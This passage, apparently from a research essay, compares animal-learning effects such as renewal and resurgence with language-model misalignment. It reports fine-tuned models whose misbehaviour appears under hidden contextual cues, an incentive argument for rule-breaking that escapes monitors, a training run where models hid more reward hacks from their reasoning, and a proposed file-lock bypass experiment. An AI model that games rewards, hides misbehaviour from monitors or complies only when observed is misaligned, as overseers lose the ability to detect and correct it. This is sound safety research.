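Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same problem in models that seemed safe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful examples, such as insecure code, and tried several ways of keeping the harmful behavior from spreading. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the harmful examples. For most models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the form in which Python programs store text. For models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, the cue was a note saying the answer was for a class.

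| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code on request, for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

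Most of these effects are not much like renewal. The mixed training combined harmful and harmless examples from the start. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on learns not to press in the dark, but the darkness has not suppressed an older habit. Models trained this way may likewise have learned from the beginning to misbehave only in certain contexts.

Only the last row of the table corresponds to extinction, because there the harmless training came after the harmful training. It also shows by far the smallest effect, 0.41%, or about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models). In an earlier study that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary prompts and 65% of the time to prompts that evoked coding. The later harmless training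 therefore seems to have eliminated nearly all the misbehavior, even when the cue was present. A trace may remain, since the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same cue.

In an experiment on inoculation prompting, models were trained on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained models said their name was Hitler in 31% of tests. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when tested without it. When the instruction was present, the rate was close to 100%.

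Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, brought the persona back in some models. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona 90% of the time in others. Unlike an experimenter who knows which box a rat was trained in, a tester who has not seen a model's training data would have little reason to try any of these prompts.

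Two changes reduced the problem. With a different dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written lowered misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training examples lowered its misalignment under that instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. The first change did not help Qwen3-32B, so neither is a reliable fix.

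### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reinforcement learning may also favor obedience that depends on context. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings an extra reward G, the monitor catches it with probability q, and the penalty is P, then breaking the rule pays on average when

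G > qP.

Suppose that the gain from breaking a rule (G) is 10, the chance of being caught (q) is 20% and the penalty (P) is 30. The average penalty is only 6, so training favors breaking the rule. If the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor, q falls and the incentive grows. Baum adds that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. This argument about incentives does not show how often real training produces such agents.

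A small Google training run, which did not contribute to any production model, provides some evidence of a related problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

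The 61% is not the fall in the number of hacks that the model openly discussed, which may have been much smaller. If there were 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of hacks then rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 by the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The model may mostly have learned to discuss its hacks in fewer or different words.

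In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, hacking words stayed about as common throughout, so the penalty probably caused their decline in the first run. But models can also hack without mentioning it for other reasons. Golechha and colleagues found that this happened more often when training more heavily penalized a model for moving away from its original answers, a penalty that applied whatever the model wrote about hacking.

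The hacking never stopped in the Google case, so it is not renewal. It is more like the result in the rats whose freezing declined much more than their reluctance to drink. Anyone who counted only hacking words would have thought the penalty was working.

### What fixed weights rule out

Walther's robot kept learning during the test, so its renewed behavior faded. If a deployed language model's weights do not change, only a change of input can bring the misbehavior out or alter how often it occurs. A prompt that produces misbehavior 5% of the time will still do so after a thousand attempts. The returned behavior therefore cannot fade like a lapse. It also cannot grow into a relapse, because a user who rewards it in one conversation does not make it more likely in the next.

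Rapid reacquisition requires a system that is still learning. The simulated network in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) relearned an extinguished association faster than it had first learned it, but only because training had resumed. The experiments by He and colleagues also brought back the habit of following hints by changing the weights.

A model's behavior can change over time without any change inside the model. Earlier messages are part of its input, so a long conversation can change its behavior for a while, and saved notes can carry the change into later conversations. Deleting the text would undo the change. The date can also be part of the input. If a model had learned to misbehave only after a certain date, the misbehavior might look like spontaneous recovery, but the date in the input would have triggered it.

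When a model's weights are fixed, researchers can give it thousands of prompts without weakening the behavior they are looking for. This is an advantage over testing rats, because every test of a rat is also an extinction session.

### Whether artificial agents show resurgence

No experiment seems to have reproduced resurgence in an artificial agent by ending the reward for a trained replacement behavior. Walther's robot would be a good subject. Researchers could reward the left arm, then only the right arm, and then neither, keeping the light the same throughout. Including a third arm that had never brought extra reward would let them tell whether the robot was returning to the left arm specifically or just exploring more.

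Language models would be harder to test this way. Many current reinforcement learning methods compare the scores of several answers to the same problem and make the better ones more likely. If every answer scores zero, the weights do not change. Golechha and colleagues skipped such cases in training. Ending all rewards might therefore leave the replacement behavior unchanged.

Resurgence might occur within a single task. Suppose a model has learned to bypass file locks, and later training teaches it to ask for access instead. Researchers could leave its requests unanswered and count how often it went back to bypassing the locks. They would need to compare it with a copy whose requests were still granted, and with a model that had never learned to bypass locks, since any capable model might try that after asking failed.
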